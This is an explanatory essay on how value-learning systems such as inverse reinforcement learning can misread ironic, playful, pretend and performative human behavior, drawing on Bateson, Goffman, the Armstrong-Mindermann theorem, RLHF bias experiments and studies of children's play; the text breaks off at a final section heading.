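# Inferring values from ironic, playful and performative human behavior

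## What is a value learner, and which behavior is not meant at face value?

A value learner is a system that estimates what a person values from what they do or say. Designers want such systems so that a machine can act for someone without a complete written list of what that person wants. Much of human behavior is usable evidence. People who carry umbrellas, for example, generally want to stay dry. But people also joke, pretend, play, vent and show off, and a value learner that misses this will draw false conclusions about them.

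A mother playing chess with her six-year-old son leaves her queen where his bishop can capture it. He captures it, she groans, and she goes on to lose the game. An observer who knows only the rules of chess might conclude that she plays badly or likes losing. A friend of the family has a better explanation, which is that she saw the bishop and let her son capture the queen because she wants him to ask for another game.

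### Why learn values instead of writing them down

A reward function is a rule that gives each state or action a number for how good it is for the person. Chess is one of the few activities where this rule is easy to write. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences, gives the numbers as 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. With this rule, a program can play against itself until it beats every human player. Nobody has a comparable rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples the survey takes from earlier work on robots. A rule for cleaning a table would have to cover the crumbs on the floor, the glass near the edge, the letter under the plate and anything else the designer didn't think of.

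The same worry arises for far more capable machines. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned that a superintelligent machine would do what its program specifies, which could fit human intentions poorly (abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report*, 2015).

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), introduced by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, infers the reward function that best explains observed behavior. A reward function can carry over to situations that the observed people never faced, where copying their behavior gives little guidance. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Route choice is an easy case for IRL because people rarely choose a route ironically.

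### The Boltzmann formula

People do not always take the best action open to them, so an IRL method needs some account of how reward turns into choice. The usual one assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

P(a|R) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Here a is an action, R is a candidate reward function, and P(a|R) is the probability that a person with that reward function would take that action. Q(a) is the total future reward the person can expect after taking the action and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each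 value by the sum over all available actions turns the values into probabilities.

The learner uses this formula in reverse, to infer the reward function from the person's actions. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019) gives the standard procedure for a robot that watches a person sort objects into bins. The robot starts with a degree of belief in each candidate reward function. After each of the person's actions, it multiplies that belief by the probability the formula assigns to the action under that reward function, so its belief shifts toward the reward functions that made the action likely.

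To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the mother's expected result in the chess game is 0.6 if she protects her queen and -0.8 if she leaves it hanging, on a scale from -1 to 1. With β at 3, a player who wants to win protects the queen about 67 times for every time she leaves it hanging. For a player who wants to lose, the ratio is reversed. After seeing the mother leave the queen hanging twice, a learner that began at a thousand to one in favor of "wants to win" will favor "wants to lose" by more than four to one. If the learner instead sets β at 0.2, the two moves become almost equally likely under either hypothesis, and the mother just looks like a weak player. In both cases the learner can't infer her actual aim, because neither reward function includes anything off the board.

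Rawat and Rust note that two fields interpret the randomness in this formula differently. Bayesian IRL, an early and influential form of IRL, treats departures from the best action as errors. Economists who use the same mathematics attribute them to something the person knows and the observer cannot see. The economists' interpretation suits the mother better, because she knows something the observer doesn't. But the economists' standard model redraws the hidden factors at every step, largely to keep the computation manageable, while her reason for losing lasts the whole game.

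The learner should also be trying to recover a person's endorsed values, which are those the person would stand by on reflection, rather than whatever an isolated act seems to express. In remarks reported by the Future of Life Institute, Kaj Sotala objected that utility functions (the economists' near-equivalent of reward functions) describe behavior but not its causes. Such a model may record that passengers prefer to save money without showing when another value will override that preference. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes that a learner could infer some of a person's values from others, because people want many things for the sake of other things. For example, someone who already knows how much the mother cares about her son's confidence could easily predict that she would lose her queen.

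### Bateson and the play frame

The family friend also knows the frame of this chess game, meaning what kind of game it is. A frame is the shared or private understanding of what kind of activity is going on, such as serious work, a joke, a game or a rehearsal. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson gave the idea its classic form in his 1955 essay "A Theory of Play and Fantasy", reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972).

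In January 1952, Bateson went to the Fleishhacker Zoo in San Francisco to find out whether animals recognize their own signals as signals. He saw two young monkeys playing, with movements similar to those of combat but not quite the same. It was clear to him, and apparently to the monkeys, that they were not fighting. He reasoned that such play is possible only if the animals can exchange some signal that amounts to "this is play". Given that signal, the playful nip denotes a bite, but it does not denote the fight that a real bite would, and no fight follows.

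Bateson went on to distinguish spontaneous signs of mood, imitations of those signs, and the signals that let a receiver tell them apart. This distinction helps explain the value learner's difficulty, because a sincere act and its imitation may look identical in a record of behavior. The signal that separates them may be a grin, a tone of voice or the fact that it is Saturday evening. He stressed that most such signals stay implicit, and some records, such as a log of chess moves, contain none of them.

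People lose track of frames too. Bateson cites peace ceremonies in the Andaman Islands in which each side may strike the other; participants sometimes mistake the ritual blows for real ones, and the ceremony becomes a battle. He also mentions radio listeners who sent aspirin to the station when Big Sister, a soap opera character, caught a cold. These anecdotes don't show how often such confusion happens.

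In the essay, Bateson expressed the play frame as the statement that everything within the frame is untrue, then conceded that, strictly, some of it might be true anyway. For a value learner, the concession matters more than the paradox, because it means that a learner that detects play can't just reverse all its inferences. The mother's groan is put on, but her enjoyment of the afternoon is real, and both occur inside the same frame.

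The sociologist Erving Goffman built on this in *Frame Analysis* (1974). Zerubavel's fifty-year retrospective on the book, also titled *Frame Analysis*, lists Bateson's essay among its precursors. Goffman distinguished "keying" from "fabrication", as Davis and Gamson (1975) explain in *Review Symposium*. In keying, people transform an activity into something else, such as a fight into a stage fight, and everyone involved knows it. In fabrication, some of them arrange matters so that others hold a false belief about what is going on. Fabrication can be harmless, as in a practical joke. The chess game is a benign fabrication, since it works only as long as the boy believes he won. So a learner cannot count on everyone present sharing the frame, and asking the boy would not help.

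### Kinds of non-literal conduct

A face-value reading treats every act as a serious pursuit of the goal it appears to serve. It relies on three links: from a person's words to their beliefs, from their acts to their goals, and from those goals to the values they endorse. Conduct is non-literal when a frame, such as irony, play or performance, suspends or alters the usual link between a person's words or acts and their beliefs and goals. Different kinds of non-literal conduct affect different links.

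In irony and sarcasm, the usual link from words to belief does not hold. Someone at a bus stop in heavy rain says "lovely weather" and expects the others to understand that she thinks the opposite. Theories differ on how they do this. Jokes often break the same link, as when a man who has burned the dinner announces that he is opening a restaurant. Practical jokes use acts instead of words. A colleague who wraps every object on a desk in foil is not trying to protect the objects. Bateson added that kidding depends on leaving unresolved whether the victim can tell it is kidding, so uncertainty about the frame is the point of some jokes.

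When people pretend or play a role, their actions mostly stop being evidence of their goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an eight-year-old who chases a pretend monster around the kitchen. She runs as she would if she wanted to catch something, but there is nothing to catch. Adults also pretend, as when one friend plays a hostile interviewer so that another can rehearse for a job interview. The friend's hostile questions are not evidence of hostility, and the opinions he states as the interviewer are not his own.

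Games are different because the goal is real within the game. A poker player who bluffs a friend out of his chips is really trying to get the chips, but that goal doesn't reflect her endorsed values. She does not want her friend to be poorer, and tomorrow she would lend him money. The encyclopedia loosely defines play as willingly taking on burdens that seem unnecessary, for ends peculiar to the player, and mentions an adult playing solitaire. Inferring that this person cares about the order of playing cards would mistake a goal within the game for a value outside it.

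Venting can weaken more than one link between what a person says and what she values. Suppose a nurse comes off a double shift and tells her sister that she is quitting tomorrow. She may not believe it, or she may want to quit for the length of the phone call without endorsing that desire. Goffman observed, in a passage that Davis and Gamson quote, that speakers spend most of their talk giving evidence for how fairly or unfairly life is treating them, and that listeners are meant "not to take action but to exhibit signs that they have been stirred." The sister would misunderstand if she drafted a resignation letter instead of saying "that's awful." Goffman based "most" on observation, not a count, but even a much smaller share would mean that any large collection of conversations contains a good deal of this talk.

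Performance for an audience changes what an act is for. A teenager who prefers hot chocolate orders black coffee because his friends are watching. His goal is serious, but it concerns his friends rather than the drink. Unlike someone being ironic or playful, he may not want anyone to notice that he is performing.

One act can be several kinds of behavior at once. A comedian who rants about her landlord on stage is joking, venting and performing, and she may also hate her landlord.

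### Lies, mistakes and weakness of will

Liars also say things they do not believe, but they need the hearer not to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. Irony, jokes, fiction and acting normally lack that intention and so are not lies. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, however, Yin has no girlfriend but wants people to think he does. When a friend who suspects a secret romance asks, Yin answers "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend" in an ironic tone, so that the friend will believe he has one. That is a lie by the traditional definition, so an ironic tone alone does not show what a speaker intends. The mother's groan misleads her son, but it is not a statement, so she has deceived him without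 lying.

A mistake is an act that the person would take back on noticing it, but the mother noticed and would do it again. J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) likewise separates accidents and mistakes from speech that is not serious, such as lines in a play or a poem. The Boltzmann formula suits mistakes because it predicts that worse actions are rarer. Irony does not follow that rule, and if anything people say "lovely weather" more often as the rain gets heavier.

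Weakness of will is harder to separate from games, since in both cases a person pursues, in a sense, a goal she does not endorse. A weak-willed person acts freely and intentionally against her own better judgment; Bloom, Sotala and Nesov give procrastination as the standard example. The procrastinator would rather have done what she put off, whereas a poker player has no such conflict about playing and only declines to endorse the game's goal outside the game.

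### Two meanings of "performative"

In everyday use, a performative act is one that somebody does for an audience, like the teenager's coffee. But Austin coined the term for utterances in which saying the words is doing the thing, such as "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth", said while smashing the bottle, or "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow." Such sentences are neither true nor false, but they can fail, for example if the speaker has no authority to name the ship. *Any Search for an Origin is Hysterical* recounts how scholars of performance later adopted Austin as a founding figure, which probably helps explain why the word now has both meanings.

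A person can perform for an audience without performing an act in Austin's sense. Austin required that the speaker of a performative utterance not be joking or writing a poem, and he held that the same words are "hollow or void" when an actor says them on stage. Two actors who exchange wedding vows in a play are performing for an audience, but in Austin's sense they have performed nothing, because the vows do not marry them.

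## What goes wrong when a learner takes everything at face value, and can more data fix it?

Suppose the learner watching the mother's chess game again weighs only "wants to win" against "wants to lose", and begins 99 percent confident that she wants to win. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every position offer her one good move and one weak move, with values that differ by 1, and set β at 2. A weak move is then e², or about 7.39, times as likely from a player who wants to lose as from one who wants to win, so each one multiplies the odds of "wants to lose" by that much:

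odds of "wants to lose" after n weak moves = (0.01 / 0.99) × e^(2n)

One weak move raises the probability that she wants to lose from 1 percent to 7 percent. A second raises it to 36 percent, and a third to 80 percent.

This is partly true, since she is trying to lose the game. But an assistant that acted on this conclusion in other games would help her lose to her brother and to strangers at the chess club. Observing more of her moves won't correct the mistake, because neither hypothesis includes her son as a factor.

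The result also depends on which moves the learner counts, because each good move divides the odds by 7.39. Three bad moves are enough to throw a game, so the mother might well play twenty good moves too. A learner that counts all 23 will be practically certain that she wants to win and made three mistakes. A learner that estimates β from seven good moves and three weak ones will get about 0.85 and conclude that she is a mediocre player.

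### Random errors and consistent ones

The Boltzmann formula suits random errors, which rarely mislead a learner for long because with enough observations the good choices outnumber them. Play departs from efficiency in a consistent direction, so more observations don't correct it. A father who races his small daughter to the garden gate runs slower than he can every time. After a thousand races, a learner that takes his behavior at face value will wrongly be confident that he is a slow runner or doesn't much care about reaching gates.

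More data can make things worse. Suppose the mother repeatedly meets the same kind of position and picks the weak move six times out of ten. Every ten positions multiply the odds of "wants to lose" by about 55. The learner is 36 percent sure after ten positions, 97 percent sure after twenty and practically certain after a hundred. If she had picked the weak move four times out of ten, the learner would be practically certain of the opposite after a hundred positions. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite a general proof that, with unlimited data, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality works out the right way to act only if the person takes the best action more often than any other.

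A recent experiment with language models shows a similar tipping point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The standard method uses the Boltzmann formula with one fixed β for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with simulated annotators and questions that tend to lead people into well-known errors of judgment. When the annotators preferred the biased answer as often as the correct one, the trained model answered correctly 48 percent of the time. When they preferred the biased answer three times out of four, it answered correctly 1.8 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent before this training. Neither lower fixed values of β nor random values helped.

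They then let β vary. A second language model judged how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and the training gave comparisons that were probably biased a β close to zero, so they barely counted. With the same three-to-one data, the trained model now gave the correct answer 67.6 percent of the time. Nearly all of the gain came from biases that the judge could recognize. The score rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it did little better than chance.

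This is encouraging for value learners, but it solves only part of the problem. A β near zero makes the learner ignore an observation. If it ignored the mother's weak moves, it would keep its initial belief that she wants to win, which is also wrong. A learner often needs to take an ironic remark to mean the opposite of what it says, and no positive β will make it do that. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a model overrules what people explicitly chose. They respond that they intervene only where decades of psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally, but nobody has comparable evidence for jokes.

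### Wrong models of people

Misspecification is a mismatch between the learner's model of a person and how the person actually behaves. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), describe how it can arise even when everyone is serious. The learner may be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk. The learner may also be wrong about what counts as an action. When an airline pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow is evidence of his values, but software that labels actions in video will either count it as an action or not, without anyone having considered which is right.

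A learner can also misread forgetting. If it watches someone reset the same password every few weeks, it might infer that she enjoys resetting passwords. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attempts a better model, which explains irrational behavior as the result of imperfect memory instead of noise, but it assumes that both the person and the learner know how the environment works.

Steinhardt and Evans also ran a small simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last one. After watching her put it off for six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise becomes very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise and ends up roughly where it began. A learner that allows for the possibility that Alice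 gives too much weight to the present never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

Testing a model by how well it predicts behavior may not expose such mistakes. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. A model that includes her goal could do better, but a few small errors would make it score worse. The mother's plan also extends beyond the record, because she hopes the boy will ask for a game next Saturday, and a log of this Saturday's moves can't show whether he does.

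Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much damage the wrong model does. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check the answer. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward of the best action plus the value of whatever follows. They then altered one part of the equation at a time to simulate people who were shortsighted, overly optimistic, averse to losses, or convinced that they controlled chance events. A learner watched each simulated person and tried to infer which reward function was the true one.

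When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than its prior, the beliefs it held before seeing any behavior. In one small grid world, a shortsighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. The learner assumes that she considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one.

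A biased person can even reveal more than a rational one if the learner has the right model of her. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whether they cared a lot about speed or only a little. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally if they did not. The learner gained about half of the available information about how much drivers cared about speed from the shortsighted drivers, and well under 1 percent from the farsighted ones. Chan and colleagues also proved that in some environments a rational person's behavior reveals nothing about the reward function, while some irrational person's behavior reveals it completely.

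Something similar may hold for play. Almost any competent chess player protects her queen, so an observer learns little about her when she does. But if a mother leaves her queen undefended against her six-year-old son, an observer who understands the situation can learn a good deal about her. The observer's model of her needn't be exact. In many of the simulations, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. If that carries over to play, a learner told that the mother was going easy on her son, but not how easy, would also do much better. But each simulated person had one constant bias, whereas the mother may play her brother an hour later and try hard to win.

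### What the person could have done

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and who never notices the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

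They simulated many such mismatches in small grid worlds, where a person picks a path to a goal and loses value by crossing lava. They measured regret, the value lost by acting on the wrong reward function, by comparing what the robot achieved with what it would have achieved if it had known the person's real options. Median regret was zero for every type of mismatch, so a mistaken list of options often made no practical difference. They also proved that, under certain symmetry conditions, the harm and benefit from a mismatch cancel out exactly on average.

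One type was much worse, in which the robot wrongly thought the best path was available and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. Mean regret was then 2.06, with a maximum of almost 25. It was 0.23 when the best path was still unavailable but the robot's list included everything the person could do, and about zero when the person could take the best path. In a typical bad case, the person has only two poor paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the path she rejected, and it wrongly believes that shorter and safer ones were available. Her choice looks like the worst path on its list, so it concludes that she likes lava and long paths.

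Games create mismatches like this on purpose, because their rules forbid the easiest way to reach the goal. In charades, a player flaps her arms even though saying "bird" would be easier. A learner that counts speech among her options must conclude that she would rather not be understood, or that she values flapping for its own sake. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err toward assuming too many options, which makes the worst type of mismatch less likely. This only partly helps with charades, because the learner would still count speech as an option. It needs to know that she is playing a game and what the rules are.

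### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of human behavior will ever be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, when actions vary continuously, a model can be as close as you like to a person's true behavior and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. But the proof needs a contrived person, whose behavior differs from the model at exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe.

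The good news is a bound that holds under a condition called strong log-concavity:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the average gap between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, measured by KL divergence. The constant c describes how strongly the condition holds. When the condition holds, improving the model of the person steadily lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be. Hong and colleagues also tested this with data from ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect piloting toward how these people really flew, the error in the inferred reward shrank.

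Roughly, log-concavity requires that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it doesn't become attractive again as the reward rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Teasing seems to violate this condition. Insults are common between people who dislike each other, rarer between polite acquaintances, and common again between old friends, so a learner could mistake affection for dislike, or the reverse. Hong and colleagues did not study anything like teasing, but they warn that relying on the bound where the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

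Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues' measure of distance can make very different reward functions look close together, and that nobody has shown log-concavity to be typical. They find that the standard models of behavior tolerate some errors but are highly sensitive to others. Even a mild mistake about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function. Mistaking a game for a serious contest is usually a much larger mistake than these ordinary ones about serious behavior, so even Hong and colleagues' bound would guarantee little.

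In some cases, though, waiting for more data does help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning what to do, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks toward zero, the observer can do well by assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values each option. If the person's choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, their frequencies reveal those values, because the person still chooses slightly worse options more often than bad ones. So what the observer can learn depends on an assumption about the person, and the record of choices may not show which assumption is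 right.

The six-year-old is a beginner, and his bad moves will become rarer with time. His mother, who is losing on purpose, may also make fewer weak moves over the same months, because it is getting harder to lose to him convincingly. An observer who treats both as beginners will conclude that both are improving.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Researchers have known since the first papers on IRL that several reward functions can explain the same behavior. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. Some of it goes away when the learner watches people in varied environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that if the environments respond to actions in sufficiently different ways, the inferred reward function will transfer to new environments, even if the learner never identifies it completely.

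In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identified an ambiguity that can remain even when the learner observes behavior in varied environments. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, which turns a reward function into behavior and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behavior, p(R), and has to recover both p and R.

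Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation would add nothing. Even then, every reward function R remains possible, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behavior from it, for example one that ignores R and always outputs that behavior. Drawing on an earlier result about corrupted reward signals, they add that whatever the learner then does on the person's behalf, it can't rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

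One alternative matters most here. Take any planner p and define its negative, −p, as the planner that does with R what p would do with the reverse of R:

−p(R) = p(−R)

If the planner and the reward function both change sign, the two changes cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R)

So the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce exactly the same behavior. In chess, a strong player who wants to win makes the same moves as a player who wants to lose but always picks the worst move for losing. Watching more games cannot tell the two players apart, because they would play every game identically.

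A preference for simpler explanations, which scientists often use to settle similar problems, can't rule out the second description, however convoluted it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing two signs adds very little to a program, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is short.

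Some useless explanations are simpler still. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, she wants to do whatever she does in each situation, so she never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such explanations are among the simplest available. They conjecture that any explanation humans would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to contain a great deal of detail about human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the explanation would have to specify by how much. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with themselves. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

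The learner therefore needs assumptions about what people value, or about what counts as roughly rational, that can't come from observing behavior alone. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share them because people routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player who may be trying to lose. Alice has a full house that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently, and she calls. If she wants money, she called because her cards will probably win. But she may want Bob instead, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big, in which case she called because his confidence convinced her that she would lose. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and the call fits both. Armstrong and Mindermann concede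 that in practice we could find out which is right by watching Alice in other circumstances, such as when she knows what Bob is holding, but they point out that doing so already involves many normative assumptions about her.

Irony resembles the theorem's reversed pair, although this comparison is an interpretation and not something the paper proves. "Lovely weather" fits a speaker who likes the weather and means what she says, but it fits equally well a speaker who hates the weather and says the opposite of what she thinks. However, the theorem reverses everything a person wants at once, whereas an ironic speaker reverses one remark and may still act on her real preferences, for example by running for shelter. An observer can infer from her running that she dislikes the weather, but only by assuming that the running isn't part of the joke.

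### Kasparov, Deep Blue and Armstrong's daughter

Stuart Russell, one of the two researchers who introduced IRL, questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. Armstrong recounts the exchange in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, a post online by February 2023. Russell pointed to a game that the world champion Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. He argued that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose and won by accident.

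Armstrong agreed that it would be ridiculous, but described playing chess against his young daughter. He wanted her to enjoy the game and gain confidence, so he sometimes tried to lose, without making it too easy or obvious. Sometimes he won by accident, because he couldn't get her to see the trick that would have beaten him. Russell had thought it absurd to say the same of Kasparov. Armstrong explains that context matters, and that a machine doesn't automatically understand what the context means. Kasparov was playing in public with $700,000 at stake. If Kasparov were playing his own daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars, he would probably not play his strongest chess, and nothing about the paper itself makes one kind of dollar worth more than the other.

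A single modest assumption, such as that people with a lot at stake mostly act toward what they want, rules out a Kasparov who secretly wanted to lose. Applied to everyone, it also rules out the complete reversal in the theorem. To that extent, Russell is right that the problem is easy to avoid. But the assumption doesn't settle the games against Armstrong's daughter, where the aim can change from one game to the next. Most of the problem with non-literal behavior is working out which kind of game the learner is watching.

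Labeled examples can supply some of the missing assumptions. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a system on behavior paired with known rewards, so it learned to infer rewards directly from behavior without a model of how people plan. It performed almost as well as possible on an existing test with suboptimal behavior, and the method can in principle handle gestures, which people make to communicate a goal rather than achieve it. But the method works only if people behave the same way in training and in use. For example, a system trained on tournament games would treat the mother's hanging queen as a blunder.

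A few labels can sometimes correct a learner that reads a signal backwards. One of the judges that Horter and colleagues used systematically mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one on some types of bias. Using 20 labeled examples per type, they corrected this by reversing the judge's verdicts on those types. This worked because the judge erred in a consistent direction within each type. Irony would be harder to correct this way, since a friend who says "great job" sincerely may say it sarcastically an hour later.

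Armstrong proposed getting the assumptions from language models. These models have learned many of the assumptions people share, because they are trained on enormous amounts of human writing that describes what people did and why. He tried this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. In one prompt, Kasparov played Deep Blue for $700,000 and made a slightly inferior queen move. GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win. When the prompt had him make the same move against his young daughter, GPT-3 answered that it was hard to be certain, but that he probably cared more about her enjoying chess than about winning.

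These are sensible answers, but the second prompt also included the fact that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter to play, which gave away much of the answer. The test shows that the model could use a frame once someone had described it, which is easier than recognizing the frame from a record of moves. Armstrong worried that a system might use the phrase "human flourishing" very well in text without meaning by it what people mean. Some commenters on the post expected this to be a minor problem for sufficiently capable models. Another doubted that written accounts of people's goals are reliable enough to learn from, since goals are hard to put into words. That commenter suggested using a language model to predict behavior from goals, then working backward from behavior to infer the goals.

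In another comment, a reader reported trying the same prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback gave the same sensible answers, while the original gave a wide range of creative but unhelpful ones. The feedback may have taught the model assumptions about what people want, or it may only have taught it to answer the question. The comparison is too small to show which.

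## How do people recognize that someone is playing or pretending?

Armstrong told GPT-3 that Kasparov was playing his daughter. People watching each other usually have to infer such context for themselves, and they start doing so very young. Bateson's explanation was that players signal to each other that they are playing. But often the action itself shows that someone is playing or pretending, because people expect each other to act efficiently and look for another explanation when somebody doesn't.

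Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, tested whether young children treat inefficient actions as a sign of play. They showed 24 children, aged three to six, three stories in which two characters had the same task. In one, the characters gather sticks for a campfire, and one picks them up off the ground while the other jumps for sticks out of reach on a tree. In another, they fetch a key from a box, and one runs straight to it while the other hops around in a spiral. In the last, they take an elevator to the 14th floor, and one has pressed all fifteen buttons. The experimenter explained that one character would do what they were supposed to do and the other would play, and then asked who was playing. Fourteen children chose the inefficient character every time, nine chose it in two of the three stories, and one never did. If all 24 had been guessing, about three would have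 chosen it every time.

This is weak evidence on its own. The children had to pick somebody, hopping in a spiral is more eye-catching than running in a line, and the experimenter who sat with them knew which answer to expect. Chu and Schulz accept that children might have pointed to the same characters if she had asked who was being naughty.

### Play has its own goal

Their second experiment is better, because it looked at what children do when they play. Thirty-eight four- and five-year-olds each fetched something twice, once to help the experimenter and once as a game. In one room, a box of stickers sat at the center of a spiral of colored dots on the carpet. In the other, pencils stood in a cup on a low desk, and more pencils hung on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump to reach them. When the experimenter asked for help, 31 of the 38 children (82 percent) took the easy option,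 but when she suggested a game, 25 (66 percent) did something that took more effort, such as walking the whole spiral.

Most of this difference comes from the stickers. None of the 19 children who fetched stickers to help took a detour, while 12 of the 19 who were playing did. With the pencils, 7 of the 19 children who were helping still went for the wall, and the difference between helping and playing could have been due to chance.

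The children's behavior after choosing the hard way matters more for a value learner. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it. Of the 12 who didn't head straight for the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral, and the other strayed for only a few steps. Some added their own rules. Six went around twice, one walked backwards, and one did five rounds, at one point putting the stickers back in the box to go again. Chu and Schulz call this conditionally efficient action, meaning it wastes effort relative to the obvious goal but is efficient given the extra rule the player has adopted.

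A learner could infer the goal of play in the same way as any other goal, rather than treating play as noise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child can step in four directions at each dot. A child following the spiral steps to the next dot 90 percent of the time, and a wandering child does so 25 percent of the time. Each step along the spiral then multiplies the odds that the child is following it by 3.6, and ten steps multiply them by about 366,000. A Boltzmann-rational model whose only possible goal is "wants the stickers" would have to treat the whole walk as carelessness. If its list of goals also included "get the stickers without leaving the spiral", the same model would identify the child's goal almost at once. The hard part is writing that list, because children invent these rules on the spot.

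Chu and Schulz also tried searching instead of fetching. Children looked for a ball that might be in a single drawer or in one of twelve others, or for a musical button on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Starting with the smaller set makes sense because it is quicker to check. When 40 four- and five-year-olds needed the ball for a ramp or the music to make a puppet dance, 23 percent began with the larger set. When the experimenter offered a game of hide-and-seek, 60 percent did, which is not reliably different from chance but is reliably higher than 23 percent. In a second group of 40, the figures were 25 and 75 percent. About two thirds of the children who chose the larger set for the game could say that the smaller one would be easier. Once they had chosen, they again searched efficiently. Of 22 children who needed more than one press on the eight-button toy, 18 pressed the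 buttons in order around it.

This experiment is less convincing than the spiral one. In the hide-and-seek version, the children chose which set to play with, and a set with one drawer barely allows a game of hide-and-seek. They also always played the game second, after doing one search.

In a separate group of 29 three-year-olds, most (59 percent) started with the larger set even when they needed the ball or the music, and only 41 percent could say which search would be easier. They may have been playing all along, or they may not have known which search was easier. Wasted effort is good evidence of play only if the person knows an easier way, so a weak chess move is better evidence of play when the mother makes it than when her son does.

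An observer who looks only for wasted effort will also miss some play. Fetching stickers is so easy that the children could only make it harder. Chu and Schulz predict, but did not test, that children would run faster down a hallway to win thirty invented "balloop points" than to collect a part that makes a toy work. Such a child would take the shortest route, so the sign of play would be the odd prize rather than wasted effort.

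### When the movement is the goal

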